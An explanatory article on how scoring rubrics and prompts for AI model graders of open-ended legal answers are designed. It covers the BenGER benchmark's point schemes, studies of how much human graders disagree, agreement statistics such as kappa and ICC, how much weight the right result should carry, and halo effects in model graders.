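# Rubrics for AI graders of open-ended expert answers: weighing the right result against the quality of reasoning

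## What does a grader of open-ended expert answers have to judge?

An open-ended expert answer applies specialist knowledge to a particular case in free prose. Examples include a law student's solution to an exam problem, a doctor's advice to a patient, an analyst's reading of a company's accounts and a written proof. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a survey of legal grading, that no answer key can list every acceptable response to an open-ended legal question, so an expert has to read each answer and decide how good it is.

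That is slow and expensive, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of it. Teachers can use them to comment on practice exams, and researchers use them to score benchmarks, the standard tests that compare AI systems. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal tasks, used a model to score more than 13,000 answers from twelve AI systems, far more than any panel of lawyers would read. Papers usually call such a model an "LLM judge"; the plainer term is "model grader".

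### The four parts of an answer

Section 12 of an invented Consumer Sales Act lets an online buyer return goods within 14 days of delivery, unless the seller made them to the buyer's own specifications. Anna orders a sofa online and picks grey from the ten colours on the seller's website. The seller builds the sofa after she orders it and delivers it on 1 March. On 9 March Anna tells the seller she is returning it, and the seller refuses. May Anna return the sofa?

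A short answer might run as follows, from the top row to the bottom.

| Text of the answer | Part | German step | US step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna might have a right to return the sofa under section 12 of the Act. | Norm | Major premise | Issue |
| Section 12 gives an online buyer 14 days from delivery, except for goods that the seller made to the buyer's own specifications. Buyers specify goods in this sense if they ask for features that the seller does not offer to everyone. | Norm | Definition | Rule |
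| Anna gave notice eight days after delivery. She chose a colour from the standard range, so the seller can offer the same sofa to the next customer. | Application to the facts | Subsumption | Application |
| Yes, Anna may return the sofa. | Result | Result | Conclusion |

Nagl and colleagues score answers to short yes/no questions on four parts. The result is the final decision, here the "yes". The norm is the legal rule behind that decision, together with the meaning of its terms. The application to the facts shows why Anna's case does or does not meet each requirement of the rule. The fourth part, clarity, has no row of its own because it applies to the whole text. It covers whether the terms are precise, the order makes sense and a reader can follow the argument without guessing.

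German law students learn to write in this order. The major premise (*Obersatz*) names the norm and the question it raises, the definition explains the requirements, the subsumption ties the facts to them, and the result comes last. German courts reverse the order in their judgments, putting the decision first. American students learn nearly the same sequence as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). The main difference in Anna's case is that an American student could open by asking only whether she may return the sofa, and cite the statute in the next step.

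The fixed order helps a grader, because each step corresponds to a passage the grader can look for. It also makes a missing step easy to overlook. Without the third row, the answer would still read smoothly, cite the right section and reach the right decision, but it would not explain why the rule fits Anna. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent prose can hide this gap.

The "yes" is also open to dispute. Another student could argue that the seller built this sofa only because Anna asked for grey, that her choice was therefore a specification, and that she must keep it. If the argument is sound, German examination law forbids the examiner to mark it as wrong. So a grader who checks only whether the last line matches has not yet judged the answer. American law professors seem to have graded in a similar way half a century ago. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein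 and Hart, 1970) studied 79 students' essays on a common contracts question and found that essays with high grades tended to discuss major issues instead of minor ones and to argue both sides.

### What a model grader receives and returns

A model grader works from a prompt, a text containing everything it is to consider. For a short question, Nagl and colleagues use a prompt with the case, the question, an expert's solution, the answer to be graded and instructions on what earns points. They also instruct the model not to use outside sources or invent facts. The model returns a score and a reason for each of the four parts, then a total and a brief overall assessment. The prompt does not reveal whether a person or a machine wrote the answer.

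The expert's solution, which serves as the reference answer, shows only one good way to solve the case. It does not specify how many points the 14-day period is worth, how much an examiner can expect under time pressure, or which mistakes are serious. A guide for exam graders from Goethe University Frankfurt warns that solution sketches often contain only one of several possible paths, and tells graders not to mark rigidly against them.

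A rubric supplies what the reference answer leaves open: it is a written scheme of what earns points and how many. Each item in it is a criterion, which the grader scores yes or no or on a scale. A general rubric puts the same criteria to every task, for instance "cites the correct rule" or "applies the rule to the facts". A task-specific rubric for Anna's case would name the points that an answer to this one question has to make:

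- it cites section 12;
- it finds that eight days is within the time limit;
- it discusses whether choosing a colour counts as a specification;
- it gives a reason for its view on that point.

The general rubric can be reused for the next question, but the grader has to work out what "the correct rule" is or take it from a reference answer. The task-specific rubric states the rule in advance, but somebody has to write a new one for each question. Its last two criteria credit a student who says "no" with good reasons as readily as one who says "yes", while a criterion that read "concludes that Anna may return the sofa" would credit only the student who says "yes".

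Some graders give an answer one overall grade, while others score each part and add up the scores. A correct decision with no reasons can get the same total as a wrong decision reached through careful argument, and a reader can't distinguish the two from a single number. Using separate scores, Nagl and colleagues found rare cases in which AI systems reached the wrong decision after applying the rule soundly, or the right decision after a flawed application.

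### How far human graders agree

Human experts differ in how they score the same answer, and in law they differ a lot. This limits the obvious way to check a model grader, which is to compare its scores with theirs.

In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every marking a different grade", 2024), Hufeld had 23 people grade 15 student scripts from one practice exam in administrative law at the University of Munich. Each grader marked ten scripts, so each script received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had the facts of the case and a proposed solution but no point scheme, and Hufeld asked them to mark as they normally would. German law grades run from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark.

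The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, and one script received grades from 4 to 14. Markers also disagreed about whether scripts should pass. Four scripts failed on their average grade, yet 27 of the 61 individual grades for those four were passes. A few unusually harsh or generous markers do not explain the disagreement, since the same person could give one script its lowest grade and another its highest. Hufeld calculated that only 42% of grades would fall within one point of a script's average, assuming that grades scatter around that average in a bell curve.

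These figures come from one beginners' exam, and some of the graders may never have marked before. Hufeld warns against applying the figures to the German state examinations, where graders have more experience. But graders also disagree when grading is more structured. In the study by Nagl and colleagues, three reviewers independently graded each of 45 case solutions using a shared general rubric and a reference answer, and their highest and lowest grades differed by 5.2 points on average. That is not clearly better than Hufeld's 6.47, because Hufeld had five times as many graders per script, and the gap between the highest and lowest grades tends to grow with the number of graders.

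A point scheme written for the particular exam may help more. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, conclude that marking with a detailed point scheme is more objective. According to Nagl, the spread between human graders in their public-law mock exam was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it.

### Reading the agreement figures

Studies of model graders seldom report gaps in points alone, because exams use different scales. They use a few coefficients, each of which can look good even when the grading has some other problem.

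Correlation, usually written r, measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. A variant called rank correlation uses only the order of the answers. Neither measure detects a constant error. As Nagl remarks, a grader who gives every answer three points too many can still have a correlation of 1. Such an error doesn't matter for ranking AI systems, but it can decide whether a student near the pass mark passes. Careful studies therefore also report the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the two grades.

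Cohen's kappa suits decisions with a few categories, such as pass or fail. It asks how much better two graders agree than they would by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 answers and reach the same decision on 84. If they had each passed 80% at random, they would have agreed on about 68, passing 64 and failing 4. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

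Plain kappa is too strict on a long scale, because it treats a 9 against a 10 as the same disagreement as a 2 against a 17. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one, and then compares the total with what chance would produce. Near misses lower it only a little, and unlike correlation, it also falls when a grader is off by a constant amount. If grades have a standard deviation of three points, meaning they typically lie about that far from their average, a grader who is always three points too generous has a correlation of 1 but a weighted kappa of about 0.67.

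The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement across a whole group of graders at once. It is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from who graded them. A value of 1 means the graders agree fully, and 0 means a grade gives no information about the answer.

The classic figures come from Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*. They collected 80 answers to the same one-hour contracts question from 16 American law schools and sent the full set to each participating professor, 17 in all by Nagl's count, to grade on a five-point scale. The ICC was .58 for a single professor, while the average grade across all of them had a reliability of .96. Both numbers describe the same grades. Individual quirks cancel out in an average, and a standard formula gives the size of the effect for k graders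 with a single-grader reliability of r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 17 graders and r = .58, the formula gives a reliability of .96 for their average score. The reliabilities reported by Nagl and colleagues also fit the formula, at .63 for one reviewer and .84 for the average of three.

When someone reports that a model agrees with "human graders", it therefore matters whether the model was compared with one grader or with the average of many. In standard test theory, even a perfect grader can correlate with a noisy grade only up to the square root of that grade's reliability. That limit would be about .76 for one of the 1968 professors and about .98 for the average of all 17. A model with a correlation of .75 could be close to flawless if it was compared with one professor, or clearly deficient if it was compared with the average.

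An ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, because graders agree more easily on a ranking when the answers are far apart. Hufeld obtained ICCs of .62, .86 and .50 for three groups of five scripts and took this as a sign that some scripts are more contested than others. But the average gap between a script's highest and lowest grade was almost identical in the three groups, between 6.4 and 6.6 points, and the group with .86 contained both the best and the worst of the fifteen scripts. The estimates are also imprecise with so few scripts. Klein and Hart called their .58 high agreement, whereas Hufeld cites a convention in psychological testing that counts values of .8 or more as good.

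A grader can agree closely with experts without judging the law. In the 1968 data, the professors' average grade correlated at .56 with the length of the answer and at .25 with the quality of the handwriting. Two laypeople graded the same papers, and their average correlated with the professors' at .63. A combination of the student's law school admission test score and the length of the answer, which can be calculated without reading the argument, correlated with the professors' average at .68.

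## How is a point scheme for a model grader written?

The American professors of 1968 graded without a scoring guide, and each applied their own standard. A model grader needs a written standard, because only the prompt can specify what a particular exam rewards. The BenGER grading prompts, which Nagl and colleagues published in full, show in detail how this works.

The benchmark team wrote two point schemes, each of which distributes 100 points. One is for 531 short questions that call for a yes or no with brief reasons. The other is for full case solutions, which can run to more than 2,000 words, and covers 581 cases from a journal for law students and 15 that the team wrote itself. Both schemes are general, so the grader takes the details of each case from the reference answer.

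### Four parts for a short question

| Part | Points | What the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 40 | Is the yes/no decision legally correct or defensible? |
| Legal knowledge and norms | 25 | Does the answer find the right norms, definitions or principles and use them correctly? |
| Application to the facts | 25 | Can a reader follow how the legal requirements apply to this case? |
| Clarity | 10 | Is the wording precise, understandable and methodical? |

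The word "defensible" in the first row allows a student who argues well that Anna must keep her grey sofa to earn the 40 points even if the reference answer is "yes". A separate instruction limits the total when the decision is wrong, so the grader first has to judge whether a decision that differs from the reference answer is wrong or also sound.

The short scheme does not describe what an answer worth 10 or 20 of the 25 application points looks like, so the model has to set that standard each time it grades. The scheme also does not convert points to the German grade scale, because a short answer does not have the form of an exam solution.

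### Ten parts for a full case

The scheme for full cases is more detailed. Nagl and colleagues link each part to a step of the German method, or to form.

| Part | Points | Step it grades | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 20 | Result | The main results match the reference solution or are equally defensible |
| Issue spotting | 10 | Major premise | The answer finds every essential problem |
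| Legal bases | 10 | Major premise | It examines the right claims or remedies in a logical order |
| Legal knowledge | 15 | Definition | Definitions are correct, norms fit, and scholarly disputes appear only where the case needs them |
| Application to the facts | 15 | Subsumption | The answer uses the facts throughout and argues from them |
| Depth | 10 | Subsumption, at the main problems | Hard points get space and easy ones stay short |
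| Method | 10 | All four steps | Premise, definition, subsumption and result are recognisable at every important point |
| Organisation | 5 | Form | Headings and levels are consistent, and a reader can find each point |
| Language | 3 | Form | Legal terms are precise and the text reads easily |
| Formalities | 2 | Form | Citations are mostly correct and the facts are reported accurately |

The two schemes differ mainly in the weight of the result, which drops from 40 points in the short scheme to 20 in the scheme for full cases. The other 20 points go to issue spotting and method. This fits the tasks, since students have to find the issue themselves in a full case, while a short question names it. The remaining weights are the same. Legal bases and legal knowledge together get 25 points, as norms do in the short scheme. Application and depth together also get 25, and the three parts on form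 get 10.

Separate scores for depth and application also help address the link between grades and length seen in the 1968 data. Among 6,959 AI-written solutions to the journal cases, Nagl and colleagues flagged 992 as long but shallow, meaning that they ran to more than 2,000 words but earned at most half marks on application and depth.

The ten parts overlap, so a student can lose points in several of them for one gap. Suppose a student defines "specifications" correctly but never mentions that grey was one of ten standard colours. The student loses points for application, for depth because the colour is the main problem in the case, and for method because a step is missing. Together these three parts are worth 35 points, while application alone is worth 15.

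### The grading prompt, from top to bottom

The prompt for full cases opens with an instruction to act as a strict but fair grader of exams by students up to the first state examination. Without this stated level, a model might hold a second-year student to the standard of a practising lawyer.

The permitted sources come next. As with short questions, the model may use only the case, the reference solution and the student's text. This guards against marking an answer down for missing a court decision the exam never called for, or crediting an argument that rests on a fact not in the case. But to judge an argument that isn't in the reference solution, the model needs legal knowledge from its training, and the rule can't correct a mistaken or outdated view of the law that it learned there.

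Four general principles follow.

- **Alternatives.** The reference solution is the benchmark, but a defensible alternative earns comparable points if it fits the task and the student argues it methodically. This is meant to stop the grader from simply matching texts. The prompt for short questions adds that similar wording does not count.
- **Follow-on errors.** A follow-on error is a later step that is wrong only because it builds consistently on an earlier mistake. If a student wrongly denies Anna's right to return the sofa and then denies her a refund, the second answer follows from the first. The grader is to judge it on the student's own premise, so that one mistake does not cost points twice.
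- **Buzzwords.** Key terms earn nothing without a definition or an application to the facts. The aim is to prevent buzzword credit, meaning points for naming the right terms or rules without explaining or applying them.
- **Concrete reasons.** The grader must refer to what the student wrote and how it fits the reference solution. A stock comment such as "good structure, but more depth needed" would fit almost any script and give a student nothing to check.

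An early mistake often leads to a wrong final decision, and it is unclear from the prompt whether the follow-on principle then protects the 20 points for the result. The principle covers the later "argumentation", which suggests that the student may still lose those points.

After the principles come the ten parts with their score descriptions. Seven of them have a full, a middle and a low band. For application to the facts, the bands are roughly these:

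| Points out of 15 | Description |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | Consistent use of the facts, arguments a reader can follow, structured weighing |
| 8–11 | Partly abstract or formulaic, but the essential points still rest on the facts |
| 0–7 | Hardly any application, mostly definitions; results without reasons or in contradiction |

The three small parts on form instead have descriptions for single scores or short ranges. These descriptions are meant to make a number mean the same thing from one script to the next. Without them, an 8 for application could mean "barely adequate" in one run and "good" in another.

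The bands are approximate, and no description covers a score of 12 for application, or of 15, 16 or 17 for the result. Each band also combines several qualities, so the grader has to decide how to score an answer that uses the facts well but contradicts itself at the end. In a survey that came after the benchmark, Nagl prefers yes/no criteria because graders agree on them more often than on finer scales, but concedes that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information.

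The model must then justify each part in a paragraph of three to seven sentences. It also gives an overall assessment and three suggestions for improvement. The justifications let an examiner see whether the grader misread the answer or applied the wrong standard, which a score of 9 out of 15 alone would not show.

However, a written reason does not prove that the model used it to choose the score. Both prompts list the score before the reason. Language models generate text in order, so a model that has not worked through the answer beforehand writes the score first and then a reason to fit it.

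The grader's output has to be in JSON, a format with labelled fields that a program can read. Each part has fields for its score, its maximum score and the reason for the score. Researchers then don't have to search thousands of free-text comments for a number, and they can easily spot failures. If the output does not fit the format, Nagl and colleagues run the grader again. If that also fails, they record a failed evaluation instead of a zero, which would penalise the solver for a technical fault. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models they tried as a grader, produced no readable score for two of 30 human-written solutions.

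All these purposes are plausible, but Nagl and colleagues developed the rubric and the prompt together and validated them only as a pair, so their results can't show how much any single instruction contributes.

### Why a program should do the adding

The prompt ends with instructions for the model to add up the ten scores, convert the total to the 0 to 18 scale and mark the script as a pass or a fail. A total of 50 to 53 points gives a 4, the lowest pass, while 70 to 73 gives a 10 and 97 to 100 gives an 18. Each grade below the pass mark spans 11 to 13 points, while passing grades span only three or four.

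Small arithmetic errors can therefore have large effects. Above the pass mark, a total four points too high always raises the grade by at least one. Nagl cites evidence that language models make mistakes when adding several numbers, and concludes that code should add the scores and convert the total to a grade. The model should return only the ten scores, because a program can add them without error and apply the same key to every script.

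Code would also expose gaps in the rules. The prompt allows half points, so a student can score 49.5. The key counts 39 to 49 as a fail and 50 to 53 as a pass, but has no row for scores in between. Elsewhere in their paper, Nagl and colleagues require at least 50 points for a pass. But the prompt has no rounding rule, so a model could round one student up and the next one down. A programmer would have to choose a rule before grading began.

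Nagl points out that under German law, the examiner judges how much a student must achieve to pass. The examiner therefore has to set the key, and the program only applies it.

### How much the points for form matter

Ten of the 100 points go to organisation, language and formalities. Language models write polished prose easily, so these points might distort a benchmark that compares them. Nagl and colleagues checked this by dropping these three parts and rescaling the other seven from 90 points to 100. The ranking of the twelve AI systems did not change, either on the 15 new cases or on the journal cases.

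The averages did change. On the new cases, the top system, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 69.3 to 67.6, and the bottom one, Llama 4, from 37.8 to 33.4. These figures also reveal how many points each system had earned for form, because the full score is nine tenths of the rescaled score plus the form points:

- Claude Opus 4.7: 69.3 − 0.9 × 67.6 ≈ 8.5 out of 10
- Llama 4: 37.8 − 0.9 × 33.4 ≈ 7.7 out of 10

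The same calculation gives all twelve systems between about 7.5 and 8.5 points for form on both sets of cases. On the new cases, form accounts for less than one of the 31.5 points between the top and bottom systems. Its stated weight is 10%, but its effective weight, the share of the differences between total scores that it causes, is only about 2% in this comparison.

So the ranking does not depend on the form points, which is useful to know for a leaderboard, but this doesn't carry over to grading a single script. Above the pass mark, ten points are worth about three grades. Nagl and colleagues also ran the check only on AI systems, and students' writing may vary far more. Even for AI systems, the form points can matter when there is a pass mark. On the journal cases, leaving them out lowered the average of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 51.5 to 48.1 points and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 50.1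 to 46.7, moving both from just above the pass mark to just below it.

The check also can't rule out that good style raises the scores for substance. If fluent writing makes an application look more convincing to the grader, the scores for the seven remaining parts still include that benefit. The check doesn't test the larger weights either, and taking ten points from the result or from application might well change the order.

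### Two other ways to divide an answer

BenGER divides legal answers into parts that follow a German exam method. Benchmarks from China and Greece divide them differently and also vary in how much they prescribe for each question.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 850 questions from Chinese legal practice with about 12,500 rubric items. For case analysis, its rubrics split an answer into the conclusion, the relevant facts, the reasoning and the statutes. Legal experts first set this framework for the type of task and then wrote criteria specific to each case. In the consultation tasks, the client's story leaves out decisive facts, and the criteria reward a model for asking about them.

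One of their examples concerns a couple who divorced to gain a housing advantage, went on living together and now dispute a lottery prize. The rubric has 80 points. With it, the grader scored one answer like this:

| Part | Score | Example of what the grader found |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 of 10 | The prize belongs to both partners in equal shares |
| Facts | 10 of 20 | The answer does not explain why the couple divorced |
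| Reasoning | 24 of 30 | It discusses fraud in connection with a receipt, but not a serious misunderstanding |
| Statutes | 5 of 20 | It cites the article that presumes joint ownership, but not the one on dividing joint property |

The total is 49. Without the rubric, the grader gave the same answer 76.5. The answer had the right conclusion and read well, so the missing statutes and facts were easy to overlook. Shi and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the value of rubrics. It shows how specific criteria change what a grader looks for, but it does not establish which total an expert would have given. Such criteria also take time to write. According to Nagl, each item in the benchmark took about three hours of expert work, including the rubric.

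The point scheme in *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) needs less preparation. The benchmark uses 310 questions from the Greek bar exam, which official examiners grade from 1 to 10 without explicit guidelines. It replaces that grade with three scores from 1 to 10, for facts, cited articles and analysis, and averages them into a final score. The result has no separate score because reaching a conclusion is part of the analysis.

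In one question, a dermatologist's assistant treats a patient with pure acetic acid from a mislabelled bottle and burns his face. In the reference answer, the assistant is liable for her negligence under Article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable as her employer under Article 922. Legal experts highlighted the passages of this answer that belong to each of the three scores, then marked the words in them that a correct answer must cover. The grader checks whether the candidate's answer contains that information and lowers the score if something crucial is missing.

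Chlapanis and colleagues left the marked words without point values to reduce the experts' workload. The scheme identifies the important content in each question, as a task-specific rubric does, but the grader still decides how many points to deduct for an omission. Their grader also explains each score before giving the number, which avoids the ordering problem in BenGER's prompts.

A test of the markings compared seven models as graders, with and without them. Two Greek lawyers had scored the answers of five AI systems to 87 questions. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the experts and the model rank one system above another; 1 means full agreement. With the markings, GPT-4.1 mini rose from .72 to .86 and four other models also improved, some of them barely. Gemma 3 27B fell from .82 to .75, and GPT-4.1 nano from .54 to .37. These are all older models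 and the test involved only five systems, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the extra guidance helped most graders and made two worse. A scheme therefore needs testing with the model that will use it.

Put side by side, the designs give very different weight to the result.

| Share of the total | Nagl and colleagues, short questions | Nagl and colleagues, full cases | Shi and colleagues, lottery example | Chlapanis and colleagues |
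|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 40% | 20% | 12.5% | Part of analysis |
| Norms and their meaning | 25% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Facts and application | 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 67% |
| Issue spotting and method | – | 20% | – | – |
| Form or clarity | 10% | 10% | – | – |

The rows match only roughly. Reasoning in the Chinese example includes some interpretation of the law, for instance, and the Greek score for analysis also covers the conclusion. The Chinese and Greek graders score the facts separately, while BenGER's grader gives credit for them mainly when the answer applies a rule to them.

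### Point sheets in German exams

Some German examiners used point sheets long before model graders existed. Each sheet is written for one exam and lists how many points each part of the expected solution is worth. Drawing on Strecker and colleagues, Nagl distinguishes three types, which differ in how they treat points that are not tied to a particular step.

A point scheme that awards all its points for steps in the reasoning might divide 20 points for Anna's case as follows: 2 for citing section 12, 3 for finding that she gave notice in time, 4 for explaining what "specifications" means, 9 for arguing whether the choice of a colour counts, and 2 for a result that follows from the argument. An examiner can also write these values as percentages of the total.

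A point scheme can set aside **a fixed pool of points for method** and list what earns them. For example, 16 of 20 points might go to the steps and the other 4 to structure, legal style and language. Nagl reports a proposal to give such a pool 15 to 25% of the points.

**A free pool.** The steps again have 16 points, but the grader hands out the other 4 on an overall impression.

BenGER's scheme for full cases resembles the sheet with a method pool, since it gives method and form together 20 of its 100 points. But it assigns the other 80 points to kinds of steps rather than to particular steps. If a case raises five issues, the scheme does not specify how to divide the 15 application points among them, so the model has to infer the division from the reference solution.

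Nagl prefers to award points for method within each section, so that they stay tied to content. With a separate pool of method points, an answer can earn credit for an orderly discussion of the wrong statute. Nagl and colleagues found this pattern in AI-written answers, flagging 541 of the 6,959 solutions to the journal cases as methodically well formed but argued from the wrong norms.

Nagl rejects the free pool for model graders. Neither a second grader nor a model has a criterion for checking the points awarded from it. The pool also brings back the disagreement that the sheet was supposed to reduce. Suppose it holds 20 of 100 points, and two graders agree that a script has earned 50 of the 80 points for steps. If one adds nothing and the other adds all 20, their totals are 50 and 70, which are grades of 4 and 10 on BenGER's key. This is the extreme case, but the gap of six grades is almost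 as large as the average of 6.47 that Hufeld found among graders who had no point scheme.

There is also a case for the free pool, because good judgment and persuasive weighing are hard to define in advance, and a student may find a sound solution that the sheet's writer did not foresee. Nagl accepts this and suggests a compromise for further testing, in which up to a tenth of the points go to overall quality. The scheme would state what these points reward, and the grader would give a written reason each time it awards them, so that an examiner could review the decision. Above the pass mark, a tenth of the points is still worth about three grades.

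## How much of the score should the right result carry?

BenGER gives the result 40 of 100 points in short questions and 20 in full cases. To see what each share rewards, suppose the courts have settled that choosing a standard colour is not a specification, so "yes" is the only right answer to Anna's question. One student writes only "Yes, Anna may return the sofa." Another cites section 12, explains its terms and applies them correctly to the eight days and the grey fabric, but concludes that Anna must keep the sofa.

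### Adding up the points

Under the scheme for short questions, the two students can earn at most the following.

| Answer | Result | Norms | Application | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision without reasons | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong decision with full reasons | 0 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 60 |

The wrong answer scores ten points higher. The gap may differ, because a strict grader might not give a one-sentence answer full marks for clarity. BenGER's prompt also includes an instruction to cap the total when the decision is wrong, which can put the right answer ahead.

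The order also depends on the share of the result. Call that share R and leave clarity at 10 points, so that norms and application divide the other 90 − R. The bare right answer then earns R + 10 and the reasoned wrong one earns 100 − R. The bare answer wins if

R + 10 > 100 − R, which means R > 45.

BenGER assigns 40 points to the result, just below this tipping point. When the result carries 20 points, far below the tipping point, the same two answers earn 30 and 80.

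Wrong answers rarely earn every point for reasoning, so it helps to ask how many of those points a wrong answer needs to outscore a right answer with no reasoning. If the result is worth 40 points, norms and application are worth 50 together, and the wrong answer needs more than 40 of them, or 80%. If the result is worth 20 points, norms and application are worth 70, and the wrong answer needs more than 20, or about 29%, so a mediocre explanation is enough.

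### What a guess is worth

On a yes/no question, a student who knows no law can guess and earn the 40 result points half the time, or 20 points on average. If the result carried 20 points, guessing would average 10. The right answers to BenGER's short questions are 52% yes and 48% no, so a solver that always answered "yes" would average 20.8 of the 40 result points. Guessing earns less in a full case, because the solver has to find the claims first and usually needs several results.

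Accuracy on yes/no questions can overstate knowledge because some right answers are lucky guesses. According to Nagl and colleagues, the twelve AI systems made the right decision on 69% to 83% of the short questions. A solver that knew 38% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest would average 69%, and one that knew 66% would average 83%. Real systems don't divide questions cleanly into known and unknown, but the calculation shows how large the overstatement can be.

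This matters little for a ranking, since every system can guess, but it matters more at a fixed threshold. For the short questions, Nagl and colleagues count a score of 50 or more as a pass, and a right decision stated clearly but without any reasoning can earn exactly 50. Each of the twelve systems has a pass rate within five percentage points of its share of right decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a pass rate of 87% and makes the right decision in 83% of cases, and the figures for Llama 4 are 75% and 77%. Pass rates therefore add little information beyond the share of right yes/no decisions, although 60 of the 100 points are for something else.

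### Stated share and effective weight

A part of a rubric can only separate answers if their scores for that part differ. That is why BenGER's form points, with a stated share of 10%, caused only about 2% of the differences between AI systems. The effective weight of a part is calculated like this:

effective weight = covariance of the part with the total / variance of the total

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. A part's covariance with the total is large when scores on that part vary a lot and answers that do well on it also have high totals. The total is the sum of the parts, so the parts' covariances with the total add up to the total's variance, and the effective weights add up to 100%.

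Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of decisions are right and the grader gives either 40 points or none for the result. The standard deviation of the result score is then 40 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 16 points. Graders seldom give 0 or 25 for norms and application, so assume standard deviations of 4 points for each of those and 1.5 for clarity. If the parts are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, 256 + 16 + 16 + 2.25 = 290.25, of which the result accounts for 256.

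| Part | Stated share | Standard deviation | Effective weight if independent | Effective weight if every pair correlates at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 40% | 16 | 88.2% | 70.6% |
| Norms | 25% | 4 | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Application | 25% | 4 | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Clarity | 10% | 1.5 | 0.8% | 4.3% |

So a result worth 40% of the points can cause 88% of the variance in scores. If its share is cut to 20%, norms and application rise to 35 points each, and their standard deviations grow in proportion, the result still causes about half of the variance.

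The effective weight of the result also depends on who is being graded. If every student gets the result right, its effective weight is zero, and only the other parts of the rubric separate the answers. The same share of points may therefore dominate the scores of weak students but hardly matter among strong ones.

When the parts correlate (last column), the effective weight of the result falls from 88% to 71%, but its correlation with the total rises slightly, from .94 to .96. In this example, students with a right decision also score about five points higher on norms, five on application and two on clarity, so their totals are 52 points higher on average instead of 40. The effective weight falls because the formula assigns part of the shared variance to norms and application. The drop is therefore not evidence that reasoning matters more, and the formula can't show whether good reasoning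 produced the right decision or the decision influenced the scores for reasoning.

BenGER's published figures suggest a strong link of this kind. GPT-5.4 mini made the right decision on 71% of the short questions, so all-or-nothing result points alone would give its scores a standard deviation of about 18. The confidence interval that Nagl and colleagues report for its average implies a standard deviation of about 28. The other 60 points must therefore add a lot of spread, either because they vary widely regardless of the result or because they tend to be higher when the result is right.

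### Why result and application scores move together

Nagl and colleagues describe the scores for result and application as tightly coupled on all three sets of tasks. Of 6,365 answers to the short questions, the grader marked 1,541 as wrong decisions, including 222 with a sound application. It also found 175 right decisions with a weak application. These mismatches make up about 6% of the answers. They are much rarer in the full cases from the law journal, at 34 of 6,959 solutions.

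Mismatches are more common among the wrong decisions. About one in seven of these came with a sound application, and nearly one in four did for the strongest group of systems. Nagl and colleagues interpret these mismatches as failures of consistency, in which a system's stated answer does not follow from its own reasoning. The second student in Anna's case made the same kind of mistake.

Some coupling is to be expected, because a wrong decision usually has a cause, such as a misread fact or a misunderstood requirement, that should also lower the score for application. The format of the short questions may strengthen the link. The AI systems had to write "yes" or "no" before giving reasons, so a system that started with the wrong answer was likely to give reasons that supported it.

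But the grader could produce the same pattern. Its prompt contains the correct yes/no decision, and it writes the score for the result first, so it has already marked the answer right or wrong when it scores norms and application. The instruction to limit the total after a wrong decision may add to the problem. A model can follow it by reporting a total below the sum of the parts, or by lowering the parts until their sum is low enough. In the second case, a student loses application points just for reaching the wrong decision.

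The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would have the model grade the application in the same text twice, first with the student's decision and then with the opposite one. The application would be identical both times, so any change in its score would have to come from the grader.

### Experiments on the halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality affects their scores for others. Psychologists have studied it in human raters since the 1920s, and researchers have recently tested for it in model graders.

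The most careful measurement comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies. Even a perfect grader's scores would correlate across competencies, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from essay quality, grader strictness and competency difficulty, then measured how strongly the differences between actual and predicted scores correlated across competencies. The correlation averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49 across the twelve graders.

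Human raters also show the halo effect. On two sets of English essays, none of the AI models showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained human raters. Sunkavalli still treats the comparison as unresolved because the figures depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. The halo figures for the same human raters ranged from .00 to .26 in one version and from .36 to .59 in another.

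Essay competencies have no yes/no result that a grader can look up, so the study doesn't show how much a known wrong decision would affect the other scores. *VERIFY* (2025), a benchmark of visual reasoning problems, comes closer to showing this. It had models grade reasoning with and without the solver's final choice, and suggests that seeing the choice may make the reasoning feel more complete and lead to a more favourable verdict. This explanation is an interpretation of the scores and hasn't been demonstrated.

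*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests seven language models as graders for a range of biases, including "fallacy oversight", where a grader ignores a broken step because the final result is right. Its example is an answer that correctly says 3.8 is greater than 3.11 but wrongly explains that this is because 3.8 has fewer digits. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) finds that models tend to give similar scores across criteria even when an answer is objectively weaker on some of them, most clearly when they score creative writing on several scales.

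In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o's judgments of correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one underlying factor, with loadings of about .8 each, where 1 would mean that the factor explains the score completely. This pattern too could come partly from the answers, since better chatbots may well be better at both correctness and style.

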